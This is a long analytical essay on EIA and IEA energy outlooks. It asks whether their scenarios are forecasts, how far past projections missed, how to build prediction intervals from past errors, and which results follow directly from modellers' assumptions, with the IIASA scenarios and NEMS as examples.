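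Specialists also judge the scenarios by how likely they seem, which is reasonable but is also how people evaluate forecasts. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, compares 15 scenarios from eight organisations in *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). It leaves out scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C because it no longer considers that goal plausible. It also suspects that many scenarios have too little wind and solar power, because output grew by more than 18% a year from 2014 to 2024 but grows by only 9% a year in the fastest scenario.

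Groups on opposing sides of the energy debate complain that the outlooks are treated as forecasts. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, objects that people often treat the EIA's Reference case as a roadmap of where energy is heading. The National Center for Energy Analytics, which thinks the IEA is too keen on an energy transition, criticizes the press for reporting the central conclusion of WEO-2024 as "a credible forecast".

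### What the agencies do call forecasts

The EIA's Short-Term Energy Outlook is a forecast, and so are the IEA's market reports on oil and renewables, which cover up to about the next five years. Forecasting is easier over such periods because most of the cars, power plants and laws of 2028 already exist in 2026, so an analyst doesn't have to guess much about policy. Errors also show up while people still remember the forecast.

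Critics hold the IEA accountable for these numbers. In May 2025 the agency raised its figures for past oil demand by more than 300,000 barrels a day. MEES (2025), an oil industry newsletter, reports that Haitham al-Ghais, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, then asked whether the IEA would also have to revise its forecast of a surplus that year.

Birol has defended the agency's short-term record. According to News Minimalist's *IEA confirms slowing oil demand projections with data*, a summary of a Newsweek report, other analysts had predicted that oil demand would rise by 2 million barrels a day, while the IEA had projected less than 1 million. "Data always wins," Birol said. His remark doesn't contradict the disclaimer, because it concerns a short-term forecast. But a good record over one year is little evidence about a projection for 2050, because policy and technology have much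 more time to change.

The IEA's forecasts and scenarios also overlap. Argus Media's *Opec reopens rift with IEA on peak demand* describes an IEA forecast that oil demand will peak in 2029 and fall slightly in 2030. In the STEPS of WEO-2025, oil demand levels off around 2030. A reader who mistook the STEPS figure for a forecast would therefore have been close to the IEA's actual forecast. After 2030 there is no IEA forecast to compare with, and the scenarios diverge much more.

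### Why events rarely refute a projection

The main criticism starts from the fact that each projection is conditional, so events can refute it only if its assumptions held. Both outlooks make assumptions about policy, and some policies are almost certain to change within 25 years. Strictly speaking, then, hardly any long-term projection is ever tested.

The IEA's projected peaks are an example. According to Evans, WEO-2022 projected that under the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS), gas demand would peak by the end of the decade and oil demand in the mid-2030s. The next year's outlook projected that coal, oil and gas would all peak before 2030. Evans had written in 2022 that STEPS was "all but guaranteed to include stronger policy next year", because governments kept turning their pledges into policy.

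American policy reversed in 2025. The IEA cut its STEPS figure for US renewable capacity in 2035 by 30% and now projected that global gas demand would keep growing into the 2030s. It gave changes in US policy and lower gas prices as the main reasons. So two years after Birol's column, the IEA no longer projected one of his three peaks for the 2020s. It can correctly reply that the column was about the policies of 2023, but if this reply is always available, a reader can't learn much about the model from projections that turn out wrong.

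A fairer test would be to rerun an old edition's model with the actual policies, growth rates and oil prices. Any remaining gap between its results and what happened would come from the model itself. This is hard even for the EIA. DeCarolis and colleagues concede that NEMS scenarios can be difficult to set up and run, and that outsiders have trouble understanding the code.

### Missing probabilities

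People who have to decide something need an estimate that doesn't depend on an "if". For a quantity $X$ and scenarios $S_1, S_2, \dots$, the expected value is

$$E[X] = \sum_i P(S_i)\,E[X \mid S_i]$$

The outlooks estimate $E[X \mid S_i]$, the result in each scenario, but not $P(S_i)$, the scenario's probability. In the AEO2026, electric vehicles make up about 46% of light-duty vehicles on American roads in 2050 if the EPA's emission standards stay in place, and about 18% if they are removed. Someone who thinks the standards have a 30% chance of staying should expect $0.3 \times 46 + 0.7 \times 18 \approx 26\%$, a figure that the EIA doesn't publish for any case. Anyone who uses the baseline's 46% as a forecast has in effect assumed that the standards are certain to stay, probably without noticing.

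(The formula treats the scenarios as a complete list of possible futures, which they aren't. A more careful reader would want probabilities for ranges, such as the chance that the share ends up above 30%.)

Investors would also need to know how likely each scenario is, not just which is the most likely. Suppose an LNG terminal would make $3 billion if demand follows the CPS and lose $1 billion if it follows STEPS. The terminal is worth building if the CPS has more than a 25% chance. An investor who thinks STEPS is twice as likely as the CPS should still build it, if they can afford the loss.

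When scenarios have no probabilities attached, readers treat the central case as the default. Denning gives some reasons in Bloomberg Opinion: the IEA has a high reputation, few institutions can afford a detailed model of world energy, and people like ready-made statistics. Giving the other scenarios similar space in the text doesn't seem to prevent this. Evans counted 180 mentions of STEPS per 100 pages in WEO-2022, compared with 173 of the APS and 155 of the NZE, but his own headline was about a STEPS result.

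Even experts read the central case as a forecast. Jason Bordoff, who hosts the Center on Global Energy Policy podcast, told Gould that he had always thought of the IEA's baseline as "the closest approximation to where the world may be headed today". With the CPS back, there were two candidates for that baseline, so he asked how to choose between them. "We're delegating that choice to the reader," Gould said. When Bordoff asked which of the two looked closer to current events, Gould gave what he called "a very safe answer" about the benefits of having several scenarios.

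Gould did explain what to look at. Electric cars make up more than 90% of Chinese sales by 2035 in every scenario, so the difference in oil demand between scenarios comes mostly from other countries. In the CPS, many of those countries lack public chargers, and only fairly well-off people who can charge at home buy electric cars. This guidance is useful, but it leaves readers to estimate the odds with much less information than the IEA's analysts have.

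### Two replies

One reply is that analysts need a fixed baseline so they can compare a world with a policy to a world without it. The comparison can be right even if neither world is likely, and some errors in the model affect it less than they affect the projections themselves. Suppose the EIA projects that Americans use 15 million barrels of liquid fuel a day with vehicle standards and 18 million without, but overstates both figures by 10%. The correct figures would be about 13.6 and 16.4 million. Each projection is about 1.5 million too high, but the estimated saving of 3 million is less than 0.3 million too high.

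Other errors don't cancel out. If batteries become so cheap that most people would buy electric cars even without the standards, the standards save far less than 3 million barrels. So this reply justifies holding policy fixed, but the baseline still has to be realistic about everything else.

The reply also works better for the EIA's baseline and the CPS than for STEPS, because STEPS may already include the draft plan whose effect a government wants to measure. Birol himself has argued against a baseline that excludes such plans. In his 2024 letter he defended dropping the CPS because it "was not a policy-neutral approach", since it left out policies that governments had announced but not yet enacted. But leaving them out is what makes a baseline useful as a control, so his objection makes sense only if the scenario is supposed to resemble the future.

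The other reply is that publishing probabilities for policy would draw the agencies into politics. The EIA would have to publish, say, a 70% chance that the President's repeal of the vehicle standards survives in court. The IEA would have to estimate how likely the governments that fund it are to keep their promises. This is a serious problem, although withholding such probabilities hasn't kept either agency out of politics. In June 2025 Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, called the IEA's outlook "nonsensical" and said that both the IEA and the EIA had become "political", according to Axios' *DOE secretary joins criticism of energy agency's oil forecast* (2025). Published odds on his own policies would probably have made his attack worse.

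The IEA already makes similar judgements about plans when it builds STEPS, but readers see only whether it included, delayed or omitted a plan, not how likely it thought the plan was to be carried out.

Neither reply excuses officials who drop the condition when they speak in public, or who give investment advice that only makes sense if the condition is likely to hold. Neither reply addresses uncertainty that has little to do with policy, such as how much oil a shale well will yield or how fast batteries will get cheaper. The EIA could hold the law fixed and still publish, for example, a range with an 80% chance of containing gas production in 2040. It gives no such odds for its high and low oil and gas supply cases.

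The obstacle is partly technical. According to DeCarolis and colleagues, NEMS can represent uncertainty only through separate scenarios, each of which takes a long time to solve. They want its successor to include simpler modules that can run many times with randomly varied inputs (Monte Carlo simulation). Until the EIA has such a model, the errors in its past projections are the best available guide to how wide the ranges should be.

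## How far have past projections been from what happened?

The EIA's projections of total US energy use have missed by about 9% on average, and its projections of oil and gas prices by nearly half. It has usually projected too much energy use and far too much coal, and since about 2010 it has projected too little oil and gas production. It is harder to say how much of this error the model caused, because many of the assumptions behind the projections were also wrong, and researchers have rarely rerun an old model with the assumptions corrected.

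### How to score a conditional projection

The simplest score ignores the conditions. For a projection $\hat{y}$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\text{percentage error} = \frac{\hat{y} - y}{y}$$

A projection of 110 for something that turned out to be 100 is 10% too high. Many projections can be summarised by averaging the sizes of their errors, ignoring plus and minus signs, and separately counting how often they were too high. The count distinguishes an agency that misses by 10% in random directions from one that is always 10% too high, since both have an average error of 10%.

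Averages like these can mislead. Errors usually grow with the **horizon**, the number of years ahead, so an average that mixes projections for next year with projections for 15 years from now doesn't show the typical error of either. *The Rationality of EIA Forecasts under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss* (Auffhammer, 2005) criticises the EIA's own evaluations for mixing horizons in this way. Percentage errors also become very large when the outcome is close to zero. The EIA's average error for net petroleum imports is 488%, partly because net imports fell to zero and the United States then became a net exporter.

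Rerunning the old model with the inputs that came true, the fairer test mentioned earlier, splits an error into two parts. Let $M$ be the old model, $\hat{x}$ the inputs that the modellers assumed, and $x$ the actual ones. Then

$$M(\hat{x}) - y = \underbrace{[M(\hat{x}) - M(x)]}_{\text{input error}} + \underbrace{[M(x) - y]}_{\text{model error}}$$

$M(x)$ is the result of rerunning the model with the actual GDP, oil prices and laws. If the projection was 110, the outcome was 100 and $M(x)$ is 107, the wrong inputs account for 3 units of the error and the model for 7. If $M(x)$ is 94 instead, the wrong inputs added 16 units and the model was 6 too low, so the two errors partly offset each other.

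*Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) describes this kind of rerun in a review of how researchers check energy models. Most of the checks it lists are weaker. For example, researchers compared one model with a similar one on a simple made-up energy system, and tested another against a few years of data. Studies of the EIA's record have mostly used the published figures instead of rerunning NEMS.

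A rerun also requires a judgement about what counts as an input. GDP, the world oil price and the law clearly do, but the EIA also feeds in the learning rate for batteries and the amount of gas that a shale well will yield. Correcting those too would leave little error to attribute to the model. The fairest test would probably correct only the inputs that an energy agency can't reasonably claim to know.

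### The EIA's own record

The EIA regularly compares its old projections with events. The latest comparison, the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), covers most cases since AEO2005, but it has charts and a data file in place of the tables of average errors in earlier editions. The most recent averages are in the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which compares the Reference cases from AEO1994 to AEO2022 with data up to 2021:

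| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Energy use per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96.2% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions from energy | 14.6% | 79.8% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| Gas use | 8.9% | 54.8% |
| Gas production | 11.3% | 39.4% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 32.8% |
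| Price of gas for power stations | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Electricity price | 9.8% | 31.6% |

(Prices are in constant dollars.)

Energy use is easier to project than prices because cars, furnaces and factories last for years, so demand changes slowly. Even so, the EIA kept projecting growth while energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s. The agency attributes the gap to later efficiency laws, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, and an economy that moved towards less energy-intensive work.

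Coal use fell far below the EIA's projections. Cheap shale gas displaced coal in power stations in the 2010s, and environmental rules led more coal plants to close in the 2020s. The side cases were little help. Many of the high-growth cases were further off than the Reference case because they projected even more coal use to power a larger economy.

By contrast, the EIA underestimated oil and gas production, because drillers learned to drill longer horizontal wells and fracture the rock more effectively. The extra gas helps explain why gas prices were generally lower than projected. The EIA's projections of nuclear generation were among its most accurate, with an average error of about 4%.

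#### Errors that come from the rules

The EIA admits that the design of its cases "contributes to the tendency to over- or under-estimate" some quantities. New energy laws have generally reduced energy use per dollar of GDP, so a case that assumes laws will not change tends to overestimate it. The EIA also underestimated wind and solar power because it assumed their tax credits would expire, but Congress repeatedly extended them.

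This is a reasonable explanation for why 96% of the projections of energy use per dollar were too high. It can't explain the shale boom, which resulted mostly from geology and engineering. The bias from the current-law rule could change direction now that Congress has ended some credits early.

#### Errors that come from the inputs

The EIA names oil prices and economic growth as the two main reasons its Reference cases miss. Its oil price projections have been badly wrong in both directions. The AEO2000's projected price for 2008 was 72% too low. The AEO2012 projected a 2016 price of $112 a barrel in 2010 dollars, but the actual price was $39 in 2016 dollars.

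Errors in projected economic growth look smaller but compound over time. The AEO2007 projected that the economy would grow by 2.9% a year from 2006 to 2019, but it grew by 1.8% a year. Over 14 years, that difference made the projected economy about 17% too large. If energy use in the model rose half as fast as GDP, this input alone would have made projected energy use about 8% too high by 2019. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that a large part of the error in energy use could have come from outside the energy model.

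### When gas output passed the high case

Shale gas made US gas production grow faster than the EIA had projected. According to an EIA table of errors, the AEO2005 projection for 2013 was 13% too low, the AEO2008 projection 20% and the AEO2010 projection 22%. The errors grew even though the later editions were projecting fewer years ahead. Production had at first fallen short of the AEO2005 projection, by 7% in 2005, and later editions lowered the projection for 2013 just before production took off. The AEO2012 had largely caught up, with an error of 6% for 2013.

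The EIA has a side case for such surprises, the High Oil and Gas Supply case, but it says that actual gas production in some years was higher than even this case projected. Oil production generally stayed between the high and low supply cases, although the EIA says that even the more optimistic projections underestimated how fast it grew.

The EIA does not assign probabilities to these cases, so strictly speaking this did not refute anything. But "high" and "low" sound like limits, and a company planning a gas import terminal in the late 2000s could easily have taken them that way.

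The supply cases are just as important in the current outlook. The EIA reports that gas production rises by 20–40% between 2025 and 2050 in every AEO2026 case except the two supply cases. Readers therefore depend almost entirely on these two cases to judge how uncertain gas output is. The EIA sets the range between them by raising or lowering a few assumptions by 50%, a round number with no obvious connection to the size of past errors.

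### What independent studies found

Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, separated the errors in projections made between 1982 and 2003 into those for homes, commercial buildings, industry and transport. They found that errors for total energy use were low because much larger errors in the separate sectors cancelled out. For example, if a projection is 10 units too high for industry and 9 too low for transport, the total is off by only 1.

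This matters a lot to anyone who uses the detailed figures. An oil refiner, for example, needs the transport projection to be right, and an opposite error in the projection for factories doesn't help. In his thesis, *Evaluation of errors in national energy forecasts*, Sakva (2005) found that the EIA had consistently overestimated or underestimated almost every quantity he examined.

Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2009), in *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, examined 14 combinations of fuel and sector over horizons of up to five years. They adjusted for weather, measured in degree days, and looked for errors that remained. This is an easier alternative to rerunning the model, but it can only remove the effects of inputs that the researchers include. The errors mostly kept the same direction over time and ranged up to 7% a year. Four series had significant biases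 over the full five years: renewables and gas in power stations, diesel-type fuel in transport, and electricity in homes.

#### Do the forecasters prefer one kind of error?

Auffhammer asked whether consistent errors might be rational. A forecaster who considers one kind of mistake more costly than the other has a reason to lean away from it. In the simplest version of his test, the cost of an error is

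$$L = \begin{cases} \alpha\,|y - \hat{y}| & \text{if the forecast is too low} \\ (1-\alpha)\,|y - \hat{y}| & \text{if the forecast is too high} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, forecasting too high and forecasting too low are equally bad. With $\alpha = 0.8$, forecasting too low is four times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is the number that the outcome has an 80% chance of falling below. A researcher can therefore estimate $\alpha$ from the share of past forecasts that were too high.

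Auffhammer estimated how bad the forecasters seemed to consider underestimates relative to overestimates for 16 series, using AEO figures for the current and the following year from 1985 to 2003. An estimate of 0.5 would mean they treated both errors as equally bad. For energy use per dollar of GDP, the estimate for the current year was 0.88, as if underestimating it were about seven times as bad as overestimating it. For GDP it was 0.18, as if overestimating it were worse. Most of the series failed at least some tests of whether the forecasts were rational for someone who dislikes both errors equally.

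The EIA calculated energy use per dollar by dividing its projection of energy use by its projection of GDP. Auffhammer traced the asymmetry in energy use per dollar to GDP, because he found none in the projections of energy use. A consulting firm supplied the GDP projections, and EIA staff adjusted them after comparing them with other published forecasts. After talking with the modellers, Auffhammer concluded that the asymmetry probably reflected individual judgement more than agency policy.

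The evidence is thin, with at most 18 observations per series and none for horizons much longer than a year. A consistent bias also doesn't show that anyone preferred it, since the rule of assuming current law can produce one by itself.

#### Biases that changed direction

Some of these biases later reversed. Editions from the mid- and late 1990s mostly underestimated economic growth over the following decade, while nearly every edition from AEO2001 to AEO2008 overestimated it. Auffhammer also cites an earlier evaluation that found long-run AEO projections of energy use too low. Since AEO1994, four in five of these projections have been too high. Around 2005, correcting the AEO for its known bias could easily have made its projections less accurate.

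Nystrom (2025), in *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook*, writes that, with a few exceptions, the old version of the EIA's model underestimated lower-carbon energy production over the medium term and overestimated higher-carbon production. Coal, wind and solar power fit this pattern. Crude oil is a large exception, because the EIA underestimated its production in about two-thirds of its projections.

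Researchers have studied the IEA's errors much less than the EIA's. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) cites six earlier analyses of AEO errors but only one of the IEA's, from 2002. One likely reason is that the AEO has a long series of Reference cases built on the same rule, while the IEA has changed both its model and the scenario it puts first. The AEO's error rates don't apply to the WEO. World totals are probably easier to project, because errors in different regions can offset each other.

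### From past errors to prediction intervals

An **empirical prediction interval** is a range around a new projection, based on how far earlier projections missed. Weather services use this method to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a hurricane's expected path.

Kaack and colleagues tested several versions on 18 AEO quantities. The one they recommend is simple:

1. Collect all past errors for one quantity at one horizon, such as gas production five years ahead.
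2. Calculate their standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely they spread.
3. Assume that the next error comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with this spread, centred on the new projection.

The interval then runs from

$$\frac{\hat{y}}{1 + z\sigma} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\hat{y}}{1 - z\sigma}$$

where $z = 1$ gives a 68% chance of containing the outcome and $z = 1.28$ gives 80%. For prices, which can triple but can't fall by more than 100%, they use logarithms, and the interval runs from $\hat{y}e^{-z\sigma}$ to $\hat{y}e^{z\sigma}$.

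#### A worked example

In the Reference case of the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), the United States produces 39.3 quads of natural gas in 2030. That is 11 years after 2019, the year from which the method counts. At this horizon the EIA gives a standard deviation of 21.5%, based on editions since AEO1994. The 68% interval is therefore from $39.3/1.215 = 32.3$ to $39.3/0.785 = 50.0$ quads. The older figure from Kaack and colleagues, based on AEO1982 to AEO2016, is only 12.6%. The results compare with the side cases as follows:

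| Range for gas production in 2030 | Low end (quads) | High end (quads) |
|---|---|---|
| AEO2020 low and high supply cases | 32.5 | 44–45 |
| 68% interval, Kaack and colleagues' figure | 34.9 | 44.9 |
| 68% interval, EIA's 2022 figure | 32.3 | 50.0 |
| 80% interval, EIA's 2022 figure | 30.8 | 54.2 |

The supply cases are about as wide as a 68% interval based on the older figure, which is respectable given that the EIA did not design them as an interval. But based on the newer figure, gas production would exceed the high case about three times in ten, so treating that case as a ceiling would be quite risky.

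Prices have much wider intervals. The EIA's standard deviation for the oil price five years ahead is 0.617 in logarithms. Around a projection of $70 a barrel, close to the AEO2026 figure for 2030, the 68% interval runs from $38 to $130. That is too wide for most planning, but it accurately reflects how well the EIA has projected oil prices.

#### How the side cases compare

To test the intervals fairly, Kaack and colleagues calculated them only from errors already known when each edition came out. They tested them on the editions from AEO2003 to AEO2014, leaving out AEO2009. For comparison, they also took the range between the highest and lowest values across all the cases in each edition. Over horizons of two to nine years, this range contained the actual outcome 13.7% of the time.

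They also scored each method by how closely its probabilities matched the outcomes. A narrow range scores better than a wide one, but only if the outcome lands in or near it. The normal distribution based on past errors scored better than the side cases for all 18 quantities.

The side cases do so badly mainly because each one changes only one or a few assumptions. In a single decade, growth can fall short of expectations, gas can become cheap and Congress can pass a law. The width of the range they span also varies a lot between editions, depending partly on how many cases the EIA publishes, so the AEO2020 example makes the EIA look better than the average edition would. Kaack and colleagues acknowledge that the EIA doesn't intend the cases to cover any particular share of outcomes. But they also quote the AEO2017's statement that the EIA "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections"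 with side cases, which encourages readers to use them as a range.

The main WEO scenarios are even less suitable as a range of uncertainty, because they all share one path for GDP.

#### Where the intervals can fail

The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and that assumption failed badly for coal. The standard deviation of errors in projections of coal use 12 years ahead was 21% in Kaack and colleagues' figures and 52% in the EIA's 2022 figures, so an interval calculated in 2016 would have been far too narrow. The two samples start with different editions, but much of the increase presumably comes from the collapse of coal after 2010.

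Large errors are also more common than a bell curve implies. The AEO2010's 22% error on gas production was about 2.5 standard deviations at that horizon, which under a bell curve should happen roughly once in 75 projections. There are only about 30 editions to learn from, and their errors aren't independent, since a single shale boom can cause errors in many editions.

A standard deviation measures how much errors differ from their own average, so it can be small even when an agency makes nearly the same large error every time. The EIA overestimated coal-fired generation in 98% of its projections since AEO2007, by 49% on average, yet the standard deviation ten years ahead is only 25%. An interval based on that standard deviation and centred on the projection would miss most of the outcomes. Shifting the centre to allow for the average past error would help here, but when Kaack and colleagues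 tried that, it made the point projections worse for 16 of the 18 quantities, because most biases didn't last.

Even with these faults, the intervals give readers a much better idea of the likely error than the side cases do, and they take almost no work to produce. Kaack and colleagues recommended that the EIA publish its standard deviations, which it did in its 2022 Retrospective, citing their method. Unfortunately, the Retrospective 2025 has no table of them.

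### Would a simple rule have done better?

Kaack and colleagues also compared the Reference case with a projection of no change. If electricity sales were 3,700 terawatt-hours last year, that projection is 3,700 for every future year. Over the editions from AEO2003 to AEO2014, it was more accurate than the Reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities.

It did especially well for electricity sales, which had almost stopped growing while the EIA projected further growth. A straight line through the last seven years of data also did well and was significantly better than the AEO for eight quantities. But the researchers had picked seven years because it worked best on the test period, which a real forecaster could not have known in advance.

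The "no change" result also depends on the period. The rule does well when energy use is flat and fails once demand starts to grow. Kaack and colleagues call its success surprising and say it probably reflects the recent history of these quantities. In the 1990s the EIA underestimated electricity sales, so a rule that assumed no growth would presumably have been even further off.

The AEO can estimate the effect of a policy, which a simple rule cannot do, even when the AEO's baseline is less accurate than last year's figure. But for a user who only wants to know roughly how much energy Americans will use in eight years, the comparison reflects badly on the AEO. For more than half of the quantities, the EIA's projected changes made its figures less accurate than assuming no change.

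Forecasters were overestimating growth before NEMS existed. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* also describes a check of earlier forecasts of energy use in the year 2000. Actual use was at the very lowest end of the forecasts, with one exception. The forecasters had underestimated the effect of shocks such as the oil crises, which led people to use energy more efficiently.

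## Which results are built in by assumption?

Some results in both outlooks are mostly the modellers' own assumptions restated. Economic growth is the clearest example, but American oil production in the AEO2026 also rises and falls almost in proportion to the EIA's assumptions about wells and resources. Other results, including the total energy that buildings use, depend less on any single input than critics suggest. Some critics say the built-in assumptions favour fossil fuels, while others say they are too optimistic about climate policy and electric cars.

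### A test for hardwired assumptions

A **hardwired assumption** is an input or limit that largely fixes a result which appears to be calculated. To find one, change the input, run the model again and compare the two changes:

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{percentage change in the result}}{\text{percentage change in the input}}$$

If the pass-through stays close to 1 whatever happens in the rest of the model, the result is mostly the input in another form. If it is close to 0, the input hardly matters. A value in between usually means that prices or other parts of the model absorb some of the change. If the value is far above 1, a small error in the input can overturn the result.

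Limits are the easiest example of a built-in result. The one-fuel market used earlier to explain NEMS settled at 57 units. If the modeller adds a rule that producers can't sell more than 40, sales are 40, and raising the limit by 10% raises them to 44. Small changes to what buyers want or what producers charge make no difference. A limit of 80 would have no effect. Someone who sees only the published figure of 40 can't tell whether the market or the limit produced it.

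A result with a pass-through of 1 can still be right. If a company is already building ten power plants and the modeller enters ten, the projection should contain ten. But the model adds no evidence for that number, so a reader has to ask where the modeller got it.

### The IIASA energy scenarios

The best-known test of this kind was applied to a study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, rather than to an EIA or IEA outlook. From 1973 to 1980, more than 140 scientists worked on the study, which examined how the world could meet its energy needs until 2030. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, presented a high and a low scenario from a set of linked computer models. Both scenarios gave a large role to fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use.

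Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work on its energy models and ended up investigating them. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he tried to reproduce the results with a hand calculator. For oil in a region that included Western Europe and Japan, the input files listed three grades of oil by cost, a ceiling on yearly extraction and a ceiling on imports. Keepin used up the cheapest grade at the highest permitted rate, then moved to the next, and added the maximum imports. His curves almost exactly matched the published ones, and for gas and coal he only had to plot the ceilings.

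Keepin did much the same for electricity. He ranked the sources by cost, from hydropower at $85 for a kilowatt supplied over a whole year to coal at a little over $150, and let each grow as fast as its limit allowed until supply met demand. The resulting mix matched the published one until 2010 in the high scenario and for 35 years in the low scenario. He took the demand for electricity and liquid fuels from the models, so his finding covers only the supply side.

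He also found results with the opposite fault. Conventional reactors were cheaper than breeders until 2005, when the assumed stock of cheap uranium ran out. The cost of conventional reactors then jumped from $136 to $146, while breeders cost $143. Because breeders were now 2% cheaper, the model built them as fast as it could. In the low scenario for Latin America, the modellers had classed 1.6% of the uranium as cheap. Had they classed 8.7% as cheap, the model would have built no breeders before 2030.

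Keepin (1984) concluded in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* that several main results came from inputs that "pass through the models unchanged". He and Brian Wynne published the criticism for a wider audience in *Nature* the same year.

Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They argued that the models were meant to keep a mass of data consistent across seven world regions. They said the ceilings came from earlier work on resources, mines and harbours, and that the rest was bound to look simple once that work was done.

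Häfele and Rogner also found an error in Keepin's work. He had written that nuclear power would disappear from the North American low scenario if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal rose by 7%. But his 7% referred to all the coal mined over 50 years. In 2030 alone, his version needed almost 40% more coal than the original limit allowed. When Häfele and Rogner ran the model with the changes as he had described them, nuclear power remained in the scenario.

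Their rerun still supports much of his case. A 16% change in a cost that nobody could know 50 years ahead cut nuclear generation in 2030 by two-thirds, from 491 to 160 gigawatt-years, and raised coal-fired generation about sevenfold. Their defence of the ceilings is fair, but it means the scenarios were only as good as the evidence for the ceilings, and the study's own report called some of its figures "guesstimates".

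NEMS and the GEC Model contain far more detail than the IIASA models did, so Keepin's result doesn't automatically apply to them. Their side cases and published formulas still allow a rougher version of the test.

### Economic growth

The IEA assumes that world GDP grows 2.6% a year in every scenario, and the GEC Model does not change that rate. NEMS allows some feedback from energy to the economy, but the EIA can start only from the three economic paths that S&P Global supplies.

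The choice of path matters because small differences compound. At 2.2% a year instead of 1.7%, the American economy is about 13% larger after 25 years:

$$\left(\frac{1.022}{1.017}\right)^{25} \approx 1.13$$

Energy use responds only partly to GDP growth. In the AEO2026, it rises by 0.2% a year in the high-growth case and stays flat or falls in most cases, a difference of at least 5% by 2050. Commercial floor space grows by 0.8% to 1.2% a year, depending on the case. If those two figures belong to the low-growth and high-growth cases, an economy 28% larger has about 10% more floor space, or roughly 0.4% more for each additional 1% of GDP.

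The width of the range is harder to defend. According to the EIA, the American economy grew by an average of 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025, the same rate as in the high-growth case. So no case assumes faster growth than the average of the past quarter-century, which included a financial crisis and a pandemic. The EIA has good reasons to expect slower growth, mainly because the population and workforce are expanding more slowly. That supports a lower central figure but doesn't rule out faster growth. The agency says it is working on cases with much higher and much lower growth.

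The National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA) makes a similar complaint about the IEA. The NCEA is a think tank and advocacy body that openly aims to move the IEA towards what it calls "energy realism". It points out that all the scenarios in WEO-2024 assumed world GDP growth of 2.7% a year, although the average from 2010 to 2023 was 3.2%. It calculates that with 3.2% growth and the usual link between GDP and oil use, the world would use about 10 million barrels a day more in 2035 than it does now.

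The complaint about the single growth path is reasonable, but that path explains little of the 10 million barrels. If oil use keeps the relationship to GDP that the NCEA's figure implies, growth of 2.7% would already add about 8 million. The NCEA and the IEA therefore disagree mostly about how much oil a growing economy needs.

### How much energy growth requires

Energy use equals GDP multiplied by the energy used per dollar of GDP, so any percentage error in this ratio produces the same percentage error in total energy use. It therefore matters a lot whether a model calculates the ratio or takes it as given.

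NEMS calculates the energy use of homes and cars from the equipment that people own. For most industries, however, the EIA sets in advance how fast the energy needed per unit of output falls, and there the pass-through is close to 1. American energy use fell by 0.1% a year from 2000 to 2025 while the economy grew. The EIA writes of such trends, "We assume those trends will continue in all the cases considered here", although the model is supposed to work them out. The EIA plans to develop cases in which energy use and the economy grow at more similar rates.

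The assumption has held up fairly well for the United States. The EIA's older projections of energy use per dollar were nearly always too high, so the economy has generally become more efficient faster than the agency expected. A similar assumption is riskier for poorer countries, where hundreds of millions of people have yet to buy a first car or air conditioner.

A single judgement can greatly affect the result of the IEA's formula for car ownership. Raising a region's saturation level by 10% gives the region 10% more cars at every income, and where few people own cars yet, the IEA has to infer the saturation level from other countries.

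The NCEA thinks the IEA expects too little oil demand from poorer countries. Indians use only 12% as much oil per person as the average in OECD countries, and Africans 9%. The NCEA calculates that world demand would be 23 million barrels a day higher if the developing world outside China used as much oil per person as China does. The calculation shows how large the potential is, but the pass-through is again 1, because the NCEA assumes a level of consumption and gets the same level back. It doesn't show that people will reach that level, or that their first car will run on petrol.

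### What buyers choose

The EIA's high hurdle rates, which few readers know about, may build in some of the results. In *End use technology choice in the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS)*, Wilkerson, Cullenward and colleagues (2013) tested how much these rates matter in homes and commercial buildings. The answer matters beyond the AEO, because other modellers adjust their own models to match NEMS.

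The researchers used the AEO2010 version of NEMS. They left its code alone and changed only the inputs that represent buyers' financial preferences, across what they considered the full range of plausible values. Energy use in 2035 changed as follows:

| | Largest decrease | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.73 quads (6%) | 0.24 quads (2%) |
| Commercial buildings | 1.0 quads (9%) | 0.99 quads (9%) |

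These effects are moderate for such a wide range of inputs, so hurdle rates don't fix total energy use in buildings. The effects are limited partly because people replace equipment slowly, and partly because an efficient device usually saves only part of the energy. The efficient furnace in the earlier example burned $750 of gas a year instead of $900, so even if every buyer chose it, new furnaces would use only 17% less gas.

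The order of the calculation also limits the effect. As Wilkerson and colleagues describe it, the commercial module first projects floor space and the amount of heating, lighting and other services that each type of building needs, then selects equipment to provide them. Buyers' preferences can change how efficiently a building gets its heat, but a 10% error in projected floor space probably changes projected energy use by close to 10%.

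Hurdle rates matter much more to anyone who uses NEMS to evaluate a policy, because they can largely determine whether the policy appears to work. A government rebate of $500 would halve the extra cost of the efficient furnace and so double its return from 15% to 30%. At a hurdle rate of 20%, most buyers in the model would switch to the efficient furnace because of the rebate. At 40%, few would buy it even with the rebate, and at 10%, most would have bought it without one.

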